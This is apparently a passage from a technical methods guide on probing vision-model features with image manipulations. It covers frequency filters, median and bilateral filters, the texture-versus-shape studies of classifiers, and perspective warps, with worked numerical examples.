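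Differences in contrast can make low frequencies seem more useful than high ones for recognising scenes. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, briefly showed 21 people filtered photographs of six kinds of scene, such as beaches and offices. Participants named the kind of scene correctly for 48.6 per cent of low-pass images and 17.3 per cent of high-pass images, close to the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. The advantage of low-pass images disappeared when the experimenters rescaled all the images to the same contrast, with scores of 52.3 per cent for low-pass images and 53.9 per cent for high-pass images.

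Rescaling can distort a test of a feature. If a high-pass image has a third of the original contrast, restoring the contrast makes every remaining edge and grain of texture three times as strong as in the photograph. A feature could then fire more because its pattern is unnaturally vivid. Matching the energy that each filter removes avoids this problem, but the two filters then have different cutoffs. Running both versions would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

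The shape of the filter can also change the result. A Gaussian high-pass filter still passes 16 per cent of the contrast at half its half-amplitude frequency, where images have a lot of energy. The second-order Butterworth filter, which Perfetto and colleagues recommend as a compromise, passes about 6 per cent there. A filter with an abrupt cutoff passes none but leaves visible ripples around edges. When contrast was matched, people did better on low-pass images with the abrupt cutoff and on high-pass images with the Gaussian filter. The Butterworth filters produced no clear difference. The experimenters attribute the Gaussian result to low frequencies that leaked into the high-pass images.

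Matching by energy treats all changes to pixels alike, although a faint shift in the brightness of a sky may matter less than the same energy removed from a face. Experimenters can instead match by perceptual distance, estimated from people's judgements of how different two images look or from the internal activations of a network other than the model under test. Using the model itself would equalise the filters' effects on the activations the test is meant to compare.

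### An unmatched comparison in a whole classifier

The same problem affects a result about blur and human vision. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whole classifiers on a benchmark of distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes in 16 categories. People had seen each image for 200 milliseconds, and the benchmark records which images they got wrong. The main measure, error consistency, is the agreement between a model's pattern of right and wrong answers and a person's, corrected for chance:

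κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Without any retraining, a blur of σ = 2.5 pixels brought a large, openly available version of CLIP closer to people on all three of the benchmark's measures:

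| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Shape bias is measured on images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the share of choices that match the outline, out of all choices that match either the outline or the texture. The rise from 0.60 to 0.96 would be expected if the blur erased most of the texture and left the outlines.

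The blur also helped most of the other models. Wolff and colleagues then learned a filter directly, adjusting its strength at each frequency to maximise agreement with people. The result was a low-pass filter that reached 0.38, although they fitted and tested it on the same images. They attribute the benefit to human vision, which is less sensitive to fine detail when an image appears only briefly. A filter built from published measurements of that sensitivity reached 0.365, almost the same as the best blur.

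In a further test they applied high-pass filters with cutoffs between 10 and 158 cycles per image. Accuracy dropped sharply and error consistency was low. This is weak evidence that fine detail misleads the model, because low accuracy limits how high κ can be. Suppose people are right on 72 per cent of images and the filtered model on only 20 per cent. They can both be right on at most 20 per cent and both wrong on at most 28 per cent, so p_obs cannot exceed 0.48. Chance agreement is 0.368, so κ cannot exceed 0.18, whatever features the model uses. The filters were also not matched to the blur in energy or contrast. The direction of the sweep is unclear too, since the caption describes a lower cutoff as more aggressive, whereas a high-pass filter normally removes more as its cutoff rises.

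Error consistency and shape bias describe the output of a whole model. The improvement under blur could occur while many features lose their activation and others become stronger, and finding out which features change in which way would require testing them individually.

### Sweeps and single bands

Varying the cutoff of either filter shows how its effect changes with strength. *Early Spatial Frequency Processing of Natural Images*, a study of electrical responses in the human brain, used 16 low-pass cutoffs from 4 to 724 cycles per image and 16 high-pass cutoffs from 2 to 362, and recorded the spectral power of every filtered version. A researcher testing a feature could do the same and plot the feature's sensitivity against the energy removed, so that both filters can be compared on the same axis.

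Each step of a sweep still removes everything above or below the cutoff. A band-pass filter keeps only a limited range, and the simplest version subtracts a wide blur from a narrow one:

I_band = (G_σ₁ ∗ I) − (G_σ₂ ∗ I) + m, with σ₁ < σ₂

For σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, the response peaks at about 0.153 cycles per pixel, or 34 cycles per image, where it passes 47 per cent of the contrast. Subtracting this band from the original image weakens that range of frequencies and leaves most others largely unchanged. If a feature's activation falls when this range is weakened but hardly changes when neighbouring ranges are, the feature probably depends on detail about 6 or 7 pixels across. Experimenters still have to compare the energy in each band, because some photographs have almost none in a given range.

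Critical-band masking, an older approach, adds noise to one frequency band instead of removing frequencies. Harvey Fletcher developed it to study hearing, and vision researchers later used it to study how people recognise letters. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied it to 14 people and 76 neural networks. They converted photographs to grey and reduced the contrast to 20 per cent so that strong noise would not need clipping. They then added noise at four strengths in seven one-octave bands, centred between 1.75 and 112 cycles per image. For each band they found the noise strength at which accuracy on 16 categories fell to 50 per cent, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds. The width of the curve indicates how wide a range of frequencies matters for recognition.

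For people, the curve was 1.0 octave wide, at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. For the networks, it was 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore made the networks fail. This large gap held for every network tested, but the exact widths are less certain because each threshold comes from a few noise levels and a few dozen images per condition.

A feature can also be sensitive to noise in a band without needing the information there. For example, a feature that responds to broad stripes might be unaffected when a blur removes the fine detail, but strong fine-grained noise could still disrupt it by adding patterns that the photograph never contained. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results even in people. One could test a single feature with both methods and be more confident about the bands on which they agree.

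### Disturbing a band while keeping its energy

A third option, phase scrambling, changes the phase of each grating (its sideways position) but keeps its contrast the same. An edge forms where gratings of many frequencies line up. Randomising their phases destroys the edge and spreads the same energy over the whole image as a cloudy texture. This avoids the imbalance in energy between high and low bands, though the new texture may activate some features.

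Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, used phase scrambling to test whether a correlation between frequency and robustness was causal. They studied whole networks, image classifiers trained with "neural guidance", which pushes a network's internal representation towards brain activity recorded from people looking at photographs. Each network was guided by a different one of seven successive regions of the visual system. Networks guided by later regions were harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image computed to make a classifier fail.

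To measure which frequencies a network depended on, Shao and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations that changed its answer and found how their energy was distributed over frequency. The reasoning is that an attack with a limited budget will concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They then compared each network with an unguided one and correlated the differences with the gain in robustness:

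| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Robustness has a correlation of 0.98 with dependence on the 28–56 band, the band that matters most for people. This is weaker evidence that depending on human frequencies makes a network robust than such a high correlation would usually be, because it comes from about ten networks, most of which form a sequence from early to late brain regions. Any property that changes steadily along the sequence would correlate with robustness in the same way.

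Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks without brain data. In 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, they kept the phases within a chosen frequency band and scrambled those outside it. They confirmed with the perturbation measure that this increased the networks' dependence on the chosen band. Networks steered towards 28–56 cycles per image became less robust, and more so with the stronger version of the training. Steering towards low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best, even though it shifted frequency dependence much further than neural guidance had. So a network's frequency profile can accompany a property such as robustness without causing it. Similarly, a feature's sensitivity to blur may match its usefulness for a task, such as estimating depth, without being the reason it is useful.

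### Frequency information at different layers

The same blur may affect features at different depths in different ways, since the layers do not all represent spatial frequency equally directly. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, studied this in DINOv2 and CLIP by measuring layers, without altering the photographs. They took 10,000 images from each of two datasets and calculated what share of each image's energy lay in each of 12 frequency bands. For every band they fitted a linear map, or probe, that predicted this share from a vector representing the image at a given stage of the model. The score is the correlation between predicted and true shares on images held back from the fitting. On ImageNet, the averages over the 12 bands were:

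| Stage | DINOv2 | CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch vectors before the first layer | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| Middle of the network | 0.754 | 0.714 |
| Last layer | 0.595 | 0.520 |
| Output | 0.508 | 0.518 |

Frequency information was easiest to read in the middle of both models. Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low scores at the first stage partly to the small area each patch covers. The scores may have a simpler explanation, since the average patch vector at that stage is a linear function of the pixels, while energy depends on their squares. Swapping light and dark in a photograph leaves its band energies the same but reverses the difference between its vector and that of a plain grey image. A linear probe can then succeed only through incidental associations, for example if bright pictures tend to contain smooth skies. The rise in scores from the first stage to the middle may therefore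 reflect a change in how the model represents the information, with little change in how much is present.

This objection does not apply to the fall after the middle layers. In DINOv2, the fall continues from the average of the last layer's patch tokens to the class token, although both vectors have the same length. The fall at that final step was larger for the four lowest bands than for the four highest. A feature read from the class token may therefore depend on broad shading differently from one read from the patches, even for the same photograph and filter. However, the probes measure only how easily a linear map can recover the total energy in a band. A last-layer feature could still depend entirely on fine gravel in one corner of the image, and filtering the image would test this.

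## Median and edge-preserving filters: texture, edges and lighting

A Gaussian blur softens an object's outline as it removes the texture inside, so a feature that weakens under blur may depend on either. Median and bilateral filters smooth out small variations but leave large edges mostly sharp, which helps separate the two. They are much less useful for isolating the effects of lighting, because shadows have edges too.

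### The median filter

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a square window around it, which is the middle value once they are sorted. Three short rows of pixels show the effect of a window three pixels wide:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated spike | 10 10 10 90 10 10 10 | 10 10 10 10 10 10 10 |
| Step | 10 10 10 90 90 90 90 | 10 10 10 90 90 90 90 |
| Steady ramp | 10 20 30 40 50 60 70 | 10 20 30 40 50 60 70 |

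The spike vanishes because it is outnumbered two to one in every window that contains it. At the step, the window around the last dark pixel holds 10, 10 and 90, so the pixel stays at 10. On the ramp, the central pixel always has the median value, so the ramp is unchanged. A three-pixel average would spread the spike over three pixels at about 37 and turn the step into a slope of 10, 37, 63 and 90.

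A researcher can predict a blur's effect on an image by working out its effect on each grating separately, but this doesn't work for a median filter because the median of a sum is not the sum of the medians. If an image has alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, an 11×11 window contains five columns of the central pixel's colour and six of the other. Every pixel therefore changes colour, and the stripes swap places but keep their full contrast. If the white stripes are one pixel wide and the black ones three, white is in the minority in every window and the pattern disappears. Irregular textures such as gravel mostly flatten out, but a feature that responds to stripes of equal width may keep firing after a median filter because the stripes are still there.

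The window size determines which objects the filter removes. An 11×11 window contains 121 pixels and the median is the 61st in order, so a white pixel on a black background stays white only if at least 61 pixels in its window are white. A long straight bar 5 pixels wide fills at most 5 × 11 = 55 pixels of the window, so the filter removes it. A bar 6 pixels wide fills 66, even when the window is centered on the edge of the bar, because the window reaches 5 pixels to each side. The bar therefore keeps its full width. In general, an n×n window (with n odd) removes straight bars up to (n − 1)/2 pixels wide.

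Compact shapes need to be larger to survive an 11×11 median filter. A 7×7 white square disappears because its 49 pixels fill less than half of the 121-pixel window. An 8×8 square has 64 pixels, but it shrinks to its central 4×4 block, because the window around any other pixel leaves out at least one row or column of the square. The filter also rounds off the corners of larger squares. The window around a corner pixel contains only 6 × 6 = 36 white pixels, so that pixel turns black. In all, the filter removes 12 pixels from each corner.

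### Why most shadows remain

The same rule applies to a shadow, which is a darker region with an edge, so median filtering removes a shadow only if it is narrower than about half the window. An 11×11 filter removes a long shadow up to 5 pixels wide, such as that of a wire or twig, but keeps one that is 6 pixels or wider. In an image 224 pixels across, 5 pixels is about 2 per cent of the width. Many shadows also have a soft border, where the light fades gradually, and the filter leaves this gradual change in brightness intact if the border is straight.

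A median filter needs a window at least 81 pixels wide to remove a person's shadow 40 pixels wide, and a window that size also removes every post, rail and tree trunk up to 40 pixels wide. If a feature then stopped firing, the missing shadow would be only one of many possible reasons.

Median filters can leave broad shadows in place. This matters for DINOv2 because Fel and colleagues associate its depth features with shadows, among other cues to distance. If a depth feature weakens under an 11×11 median filter, it may depend on texture, thin lines or small shadows. If it doesn't weaken, it may still depend on broad shadows. A more direct test of whether a feature depends on shadows would brighten only the shaded region, or render the same scene with a lamp in two different positions.

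### The bilateral filter

A bilateral filter is a weighted average, like a Gaussian blur, but it gives less weight to neighbours whose brightness differs from that of the central pixel:

I′(x) = (1/W) Σ I(y) · exp(−|x − y|² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−(I(x) − I(y))² / 2σᵣ²)

The sum runs over all pixels y in a window around pixel x, and W is the sum of the weights. The first width, σₛ, is measured in pixels and sets how far the averaging reaches. The second, σᵣ, is measured in brightness and sets how much a neighbour can differ from x before it has little weight in the average.

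If σᵣ is 30 grey levels, a neighbour that differs by 15 levels, such as a pixel on another grain of sand, has a brightness weight of 0.88, so the average smooths the difference away. A neighbour across an outline that differs by 150 levels has a weight of about 0.000004, so the two sides hardly mix and the outline stays sharp. If σᵣ is very large, every neighbour has a brightness weight close to 1 and the filter becomes an ordinary Gaussian blur.

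The median filter therefore removes detail mainly by size, and the bilateral filter mainly by contrast. A thin black wire against a white sky disappears under a large enough median window but survives a bilateral filter with a small σᵣ. A zebra's stripes also survive that bilateral filter, although most people would call them texture, while faint wrinkles in a wall disappear, even long ones. Neither filter removes broad lighting. The interior of a wide shadow is close to uniform, so filtering changes it little, and the shadow's border survives if it is gradual or high in contrast.

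### Preserving edges and enhancing them

Edge-preserving smoothing keeps an edge at roughly its original contrast and weakens what surrounds it. Edge enhancement increases the contrast of the edge itself. A common method, unsharp masking, adds back the difference between the image and a blurred copy:

I_sharp = I + α(I − G_σ ∗ I)

In the row of pixels used earlier to illustrate high-pass filtering, brightness jumped from 106 to 166, and the blurred values of those two pixels were 130 and 142. With α = 1, the two pixels become 106 − 24 = 82 and 166 + 24 = 190, so the step grows from 60 to 108 grey levels. A median filter would have left it at 60.

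Enhancement amplifies all fine detail, so it strengthens gravel, hair and film grain as well as edges. An outline feature and a texture feature could therefore both fire more strongly on the enhanced image. Edge-preserving smoothing is more likely to distinguish them, because it should weaken the texture feature's response and change the outline feature's response little. A feature may also fire more on an enhanced image simply because the edges are unnaturally strong, as with rescaled high-pass images.

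### Measuring what each filter removes

A filter's name is no guarantee of what it does to real photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured the effects of seven manipulations on 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They used two measures of texture and two of shape, all calculated on greyscale copies:

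- Local variance: they cut the image into 11×11 windows, calculated the variance of the pixel values in each, and averaged the results.
- High-frequency energy: they calculated the share of the image's Fourier energy that lies beyond a radius of 11 from zero frequency. In a 224-pixel image this means stripes less than about 20 pixels apart.
- Edge similarity: they made a map of edge strength for the original and for the filtered image, and compared the two with a standard index of structural similarity.
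- Gradient correlation: they correlated the horizontal changes in brightness in the two images, did the same for the vertical changes, and averaged the two correlations.

They divided each score by that of the unaltered image, so 1 means that the filter preserved the property completely. The texture score is the mean of the first two measures and the shape score the mean of the last two:

| Manipulation | Texture retained | Shape retained |
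|---|---|---|
| Non-local means (averages similar-looking patches) | 0.706 | 0.797 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Median filter, 11×11 | 0.357 | 0.506 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| Box blur, 11×11 (plain average) | 0.193 | 0.363 |
| Patch rotation, 6×6 grid | 1.000 | 0.293 |
| Patch shuffling, 6×6 grid | 1.000 | 0.176 |

Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter as their main way to suppress texture because it offered the best trade-off between removing texture and preserving shape, and it kept this advantage when they varied the filter sizes from 5 to 15 pixels. Despite its reputation for preserving edges, the median filter preserved less shape than the Gaussian blur while removing about as much texture. This is probably because an 11×11 median window deletes lines up to 5 pixels wide and rounds corners, while a blur with σ = 2 leaves them faint but in place.

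Because of that difference, comparing the two filters can help show what a feature depends on. If the median filter weakens the feature more than the blur does, it plausibly depends on thin lines or corners, whereas a larger effect from the blur means it more likely depends on the sharpness of larger edges.

The bilateral filter's window was 11 pixels wide and σₛ was 75. A neighbour 5 pixels away had 99.8 per cent of the centre pixel's distance weight, so the window set the filter's reach and σₛ had almost no effect. With σᵣ at 170, a neighbour that differs by 150 grey levels still has a weight of 0.68 in a greyscale image, which would protect edges poorly. Some implementations add up the differences in the red, green and blue channels, which triples the difference at a grey edge to 450 and lowers the weight to 0.03. The same settings can therefore produce quite different images, depending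 on how the implementation calculates the difference between pixels.

The four measures overlap. A strong outline raises local variance, so the texture score partly measures shape. The edges of pebbles count towards both shape measures, so removing gravel lowers them even if every object's outline stays intact. The texture measures are capped at 1, which would hide any fine detail that shuffling adds at the seams between patches.

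None of the four scores measures lighting. Gradient correlation responds to shadow edges but can't distinguish them from object outlines. A filter could keep or remove a broad, soft shadow with little effect on any score. The validation therefore supports using these filters to reduce texture, but it doesn't show whether they suppress shadows.

### The claim that networks prefer texture

The filters were part of an argument about how whole classifiers recognise objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) had argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), unlike people, rely more on texture than on the overall shape of objects. The networks they tested did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. But such pictures are very different from the training photographs, so the networks might have done worse because the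 images were unfamiliar.

To avoid this problem, Geirhos and colleagues made images with conflicting cues, which Wolff and colleagues later used to measure shape bias. They selected 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures that all four of the networks they tested classified correctly. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 combinations. Ten people saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories. Shape bias was 95.9 per cent for people, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard CNN, and between 17 and 43 per cent for the other three networks.

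Several further experiments supported the result. People instructed to pick the texture still showed a substantial preference for shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent, so the preference for texture was not built into the architecture. They also tested networks that can only use pieces of an image 9 pixels wide. The correct label was among such a network's five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so small local patterns are evidently enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network of this kind trained and tested on the repainted photographs reached only 10.0 per cent. The networks' preference for texture was weaker in one control, in which the experimenters filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer.

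Burgert and colleagues object that the repainted images do not isolate texture. The transferred texture includes colours and pieces of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. People also answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. A more basic objection is that a conflict shows only which cue determines the answer when the two disagree. A network may follow texture in a conflict and still lose little accuracy when the texture is missing, if the shape alone is enough.

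### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, removed colour by converting to greyscale, and disrupted shape with patch shuffling, which cuts the picture into a grid of equal squares and rearranges them at random. A 3×3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, mainly breaks up global shape (the overall outline). A 6×6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape (parts such as heads and wheels).

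Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from an alphabetical grid of category names. They could also answer "not clear". The networks classified the same images. The results are shares of the accuracy on unaltered photographs:

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
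| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture and almost three quarters when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mostly on local shape. In a wider test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88 per cent lost more accuracy under local-shape suppression than under texture suppression. The exceptions with unusually low dependence on local shape included zebras, corn and stone walls, which have distinctive surface patterns.

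Modern training raised ResNet-50's score under local-shape suppression from 27.6 to 61.8 per cent, so the architecture alone can't explain the weakness. But this training may have prepared the network for the test, because it included erasing rectangles from training images or pasting in rectangles from other images, which creates seams like those of patch shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may affect their results for pretrained models.

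The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is smaller than the titles of the two papers suggest. Geirhos and colleagues use "texture" to mean any region whose statistics are the same throughout, including a crowd of bottles, each with a recognisable shape. Much of what they call texture would therefore count as local shape in the later study. They mainly claimed that texture matters more than global shape, and the basic ResNet-50 lost only 17 per cent of its accuracy when large squares were shuffled. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognises objects from medium-sized pieces and depends little on how those pieces are arranged.

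### Damage from the shuffling itself

Shuffling also adds straight seams that photographs don't contain. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from shuffled images onto the unshuffled originals as a grid of thin lines. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0 per cent of its original accuracy when only the lines were added, and 6.9 per cent when the images were fully shuffled. The ResNet-50 with modern training kept 55.4 per cent with the lines and 34.4 per cent with full shuffling.

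Full shuffling did more damage in every case, so the seams do not explain the whole effect, though they may explain a lot of it. For the second network, the lines caused a loss of 44.6 points out of 65.6. The lines also interrupt real contours, as Burgert and colleagues note, so part of that loss may come from damage to shape. For ConvNeXtV2, the lines caused a loss of only 8.9 points out of 65.3, which makes its result much better evidence that the arrangement of the pieces matters.

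In a test of DINOv2's features, a grid that lines up with the model's patches could avoid some of this damage. In a 224-pixel image, each square of a 4×4 grid covers exactly 4 by 4 patches, and each square of an 8×8 grid covers 2 by 2. The seams then fall between patches, so each patch keeps the same pixels and only its position changes. Squares from a 3×3 or 6×6 grid cut through patches and change their contents.

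### Unequal doses

A more serious weakness of the comparison between texture and shape is that the two manipulations differ in strength, as unmatched blurs and high-pass filters also do. By the study's measures, the bilateral filter removed about half of the texture cue (leaving 0.521 of the texture score), while shuffling on a 6×6 grid removed more than four fifths of the shape cue (leaving 0.176 of the shape score).

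Dividing each loss by the share of the cue removed would be a simple correction, but it relies on two unlikely assumptions. For the basic ResNet-50, it gives 0.205/0.479 = 0.43 for texture and 0.724/0.824 = 0.88 for shape, so the loss would still be larger for shape. This assumes that a point on the texture score is as useful to the network as a point on the shape score, and that accuracy falls linearly as a cue disappears. If the network can recognise a leopard until 80 per cent of its texture has gone, removing half will barely reduce accuracy, however important the texture is.

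Burgert and colleagues accept that their manipulations reduce a cue without removing it, and that shape, texture and colour cannot be fully separated. They also suppressed two cues at once, using networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on other photograph datasets. Accuracy was highest when they tried to keep only shape, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour. This shows that the order holds when the other cues are weaker, but the cues were probably still not suppressed equally. The "shape only" images were made with a bilateral filter and greyscale conversion, so they probably kept much of their texture, while shuffling had destroyed most of the shape in the "texture only" images.

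Comparisons within one column of the table avoid the problem, because the people and models were tested on images with the same damage. So we can conclude that people did better than the basic ResNet-50 on both the bilateral-filtered and the shuffled images. Features can be compared in the same way. If the same filter on the same pictures gives one feature a sensitivity of 0.6 and another 0.1, the first is more sensitive to what the filter changes.

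### Later replies

Two studies from 2026 questioned the evidence on both sides. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the repainted images are often hard to read. People identified the shape in 78 per cent of them and the texture in only 42 per cent. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

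Kim and colleagues made new images that show each cue separately, with white contours on black for shape and rearranged pieces of an object's surface for texture. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the repainted images. This agrees with the claim that the network has no strong texture bias. However, the new set uses ten categories chosen for their distinctive shapes and ten for their distinctive textures, and a different choice could change the score.

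They also tested the suppression benchmark of Burgert and colleagues on versions of ResNet-50 with different training. Networks trained on images with distorted textures should have shifted towards shape, but the benchmark showed no significant change (p = 0.82). It also showed no significant change for networks trained by contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly (p = 0.19). These results count against the benchmark only if the training had its intended effect, and the groups were small, with five and three networks.

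Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, addressed the problem of dose directly. They point out that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores, although the object is as recognisable as before. They therefore measured how much each manipulation blurs the differences between categories. They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

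SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the index is 0.25. At settings with similar index values, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy under Gaussian blur than under grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly. This suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

The choice of filters may explain most of this reversal. As well as matching the doses, Jiang and colleagues replaced both of the earlier study's main manipulations, using a Gaussian blur instead of a bilateral filter and grid distortion instead of shuffling. In their pilot test, which used fixed settings before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72.3 per cent under distortion. A Gaussian blur also damages outlines more than a bilateral filter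 does, so some of the loss under blur may come from damage to shape.

The index itself has a weakness, because Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 images to find the measurements that best separate the categories and to calculate the clean value of J. With up to 512 dimensions to choose from, the clean images may look better separated than they are, and the index could then partly measure how far an image has moved from its original version. They limit their conclusion to the filters, models, images and measurements they used.

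Some researchers now use shuffling and conflicting cues together. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a network trained to favour edges chose shape more often than its baseline when the cues conflicted. Its accuracy also fell more steeply than the baseline's as the shuffled squares became smaller. Both networks received the same shuffled images, so the comparison does not require shape and texture to share a scale. The paper claims only a shift in preference towards shape, because choosing shape more often when cues conflict does not prove that the network relies less on texture.

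## Warping: perspective and spatial layout

Warping moves the pixels of an image smoothly to new positions, so it can tilt, stretch or bend the lines that give a scene its perspective. Patch shuffling also disturbs layout, but it cuts the image up and adds seams. Warping is therefore the natural test for a feature that seems to depend on converging lines, provided the warp changes how they converge.

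### Moving pixels by a formula

A warp starts from a coordinate map, a formula that gives each point (x, y) of the original a new position (x′, y′). Software usually runs the formula backwards to find which point of the original should appear at each pixel of the new picture. That point seldom falls exactly on a pixel, so the software must resample the original. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. For example, a point halfway between two pixels of brightness 100 and 140 gets a brightness of 120.

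An affine map has the form x′ = ax + by + c, y′ = dx + ey + f. It can shift, rotate, scale, stretch or shear a picture, but it keeps parallel lines parallel, so it cannot make two parallel rails converge.

A homography divides both coordinates by a third expression:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1), y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

Homographies are the maps between two camera views of the same plane, such as a flat façade photographed from the front and from one side. Straight lines stay straight, but parallel lines generally stop being parallel. If g and h are both zero, the map is affine.

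Any other smooth warp bends at least some straight lines. The barrel distortion of a wide-angle lens is one example.

| Map | Straight lines | Parallel lines | Converging lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | Stay straight | Stay parallel | Still converge |
| Homography | Stay straight | Usually converge | Converge at a new point, or become parallel |
| Smooth non-projective warp | Some or all bend | May bend or change spacing | May become curves |

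### Making parallel lines converge

Take a picture 224 pixels wide and high, with x measured from the centre line and y measured upwards from the bottom edge. Consider the homography

(x, y) → (x/(1 + py), y/(1 + py)), with p = 0.002

A vertical line consists of all points with x = c. Its new horizontal position is x′ = c/(1 + py). Because 1/(1 + py) equals 1 − py′, this is the same as

x′ = c(1 − py′)

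This describes a straight line. At y′ = 1/p = 500, x′ is zero for every c, so the lines that were vertical all converge on (0, 500), far above the top of the picture. Horizontal lines stay horizontal but get closer together towards the top. If they were 28 pixels apart, the lowest gap becomes 26.5 pixels and the highest 13.9. A brick wall photographed from straight ahead looks as if the camera had been tilted upwards. Its edges converge and its bricks get smaller towards the top, which are both cues to distance that the original lacked.

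If the picture already has perspective, the same warp moves the vanishing point. Rails that met at (0, 150) now meet at about (0, 115) and are still straight. A feature that responds to converging lines might not change, and a researcher who thought the warp had destroyed the perspective would wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't use it. Removing the convergence of one set of lines requires a homography chosen for that set. Replacing p with −p, for example, makes lines that met at (0, 500) parallel, but it also makes vertical lines spread apart towards the top.

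Bending the rails requires a non-projective warp, such as

(x, y) → (x + 6 sin(2πy/112), y)

Shifting each row of an image sideways, by an amount that rises and falls with height, turns every vertical line into a wave that leans up to 19 degrees to either side. All points in a row move the same distance, so the gap between the rails of a railway track narrows towards the horizon exactly as before. A feature that stops firing may need straight edges, while one that keeps firing may be using the narrowing gap.

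A fall in activation under a homography would suggest that a feature is sensitive to where lines converge or how steeply, whereas a fall under a wave warp would suggest that it is sensitive to whether lines are straight. Researchers therefore need to specify which warp they used. Fel and colleagues found that warping affected the perspective-related features in DINOv2, but they describe the warp only as "geometric warping to distort perspective cues".

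### Side effects and controls

Interpolation blurs the picture unevenly, because some points fall closer to a pixel than others. Halfway between two pixels, averaging multiplies the contrast of stripes with a frequency of f cycles per pixel by cos(πf), so stripes 8 pixels apart keep 92 per cent of their contrast and stripes 4 pixels apart keep 71 per cent. Shrinking does more damage, because it can make detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent. Near the top edge, the homography above reduces heights to 48 per cent, so horizontal stripes 4 pixels apart end up 1.9 pixels apart, just below the grid's limit of 2 pixels.

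Warping a picture can also blur it. To control for this, the picture is warped and then unwarped, which restores the layout but not the lost detail. If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.6 to the warp and 0.1 to the control, blurring probably explains little of its sensitivity to the warp. The control resamples the picture twice, so it will often overstate the effect of the blurring.

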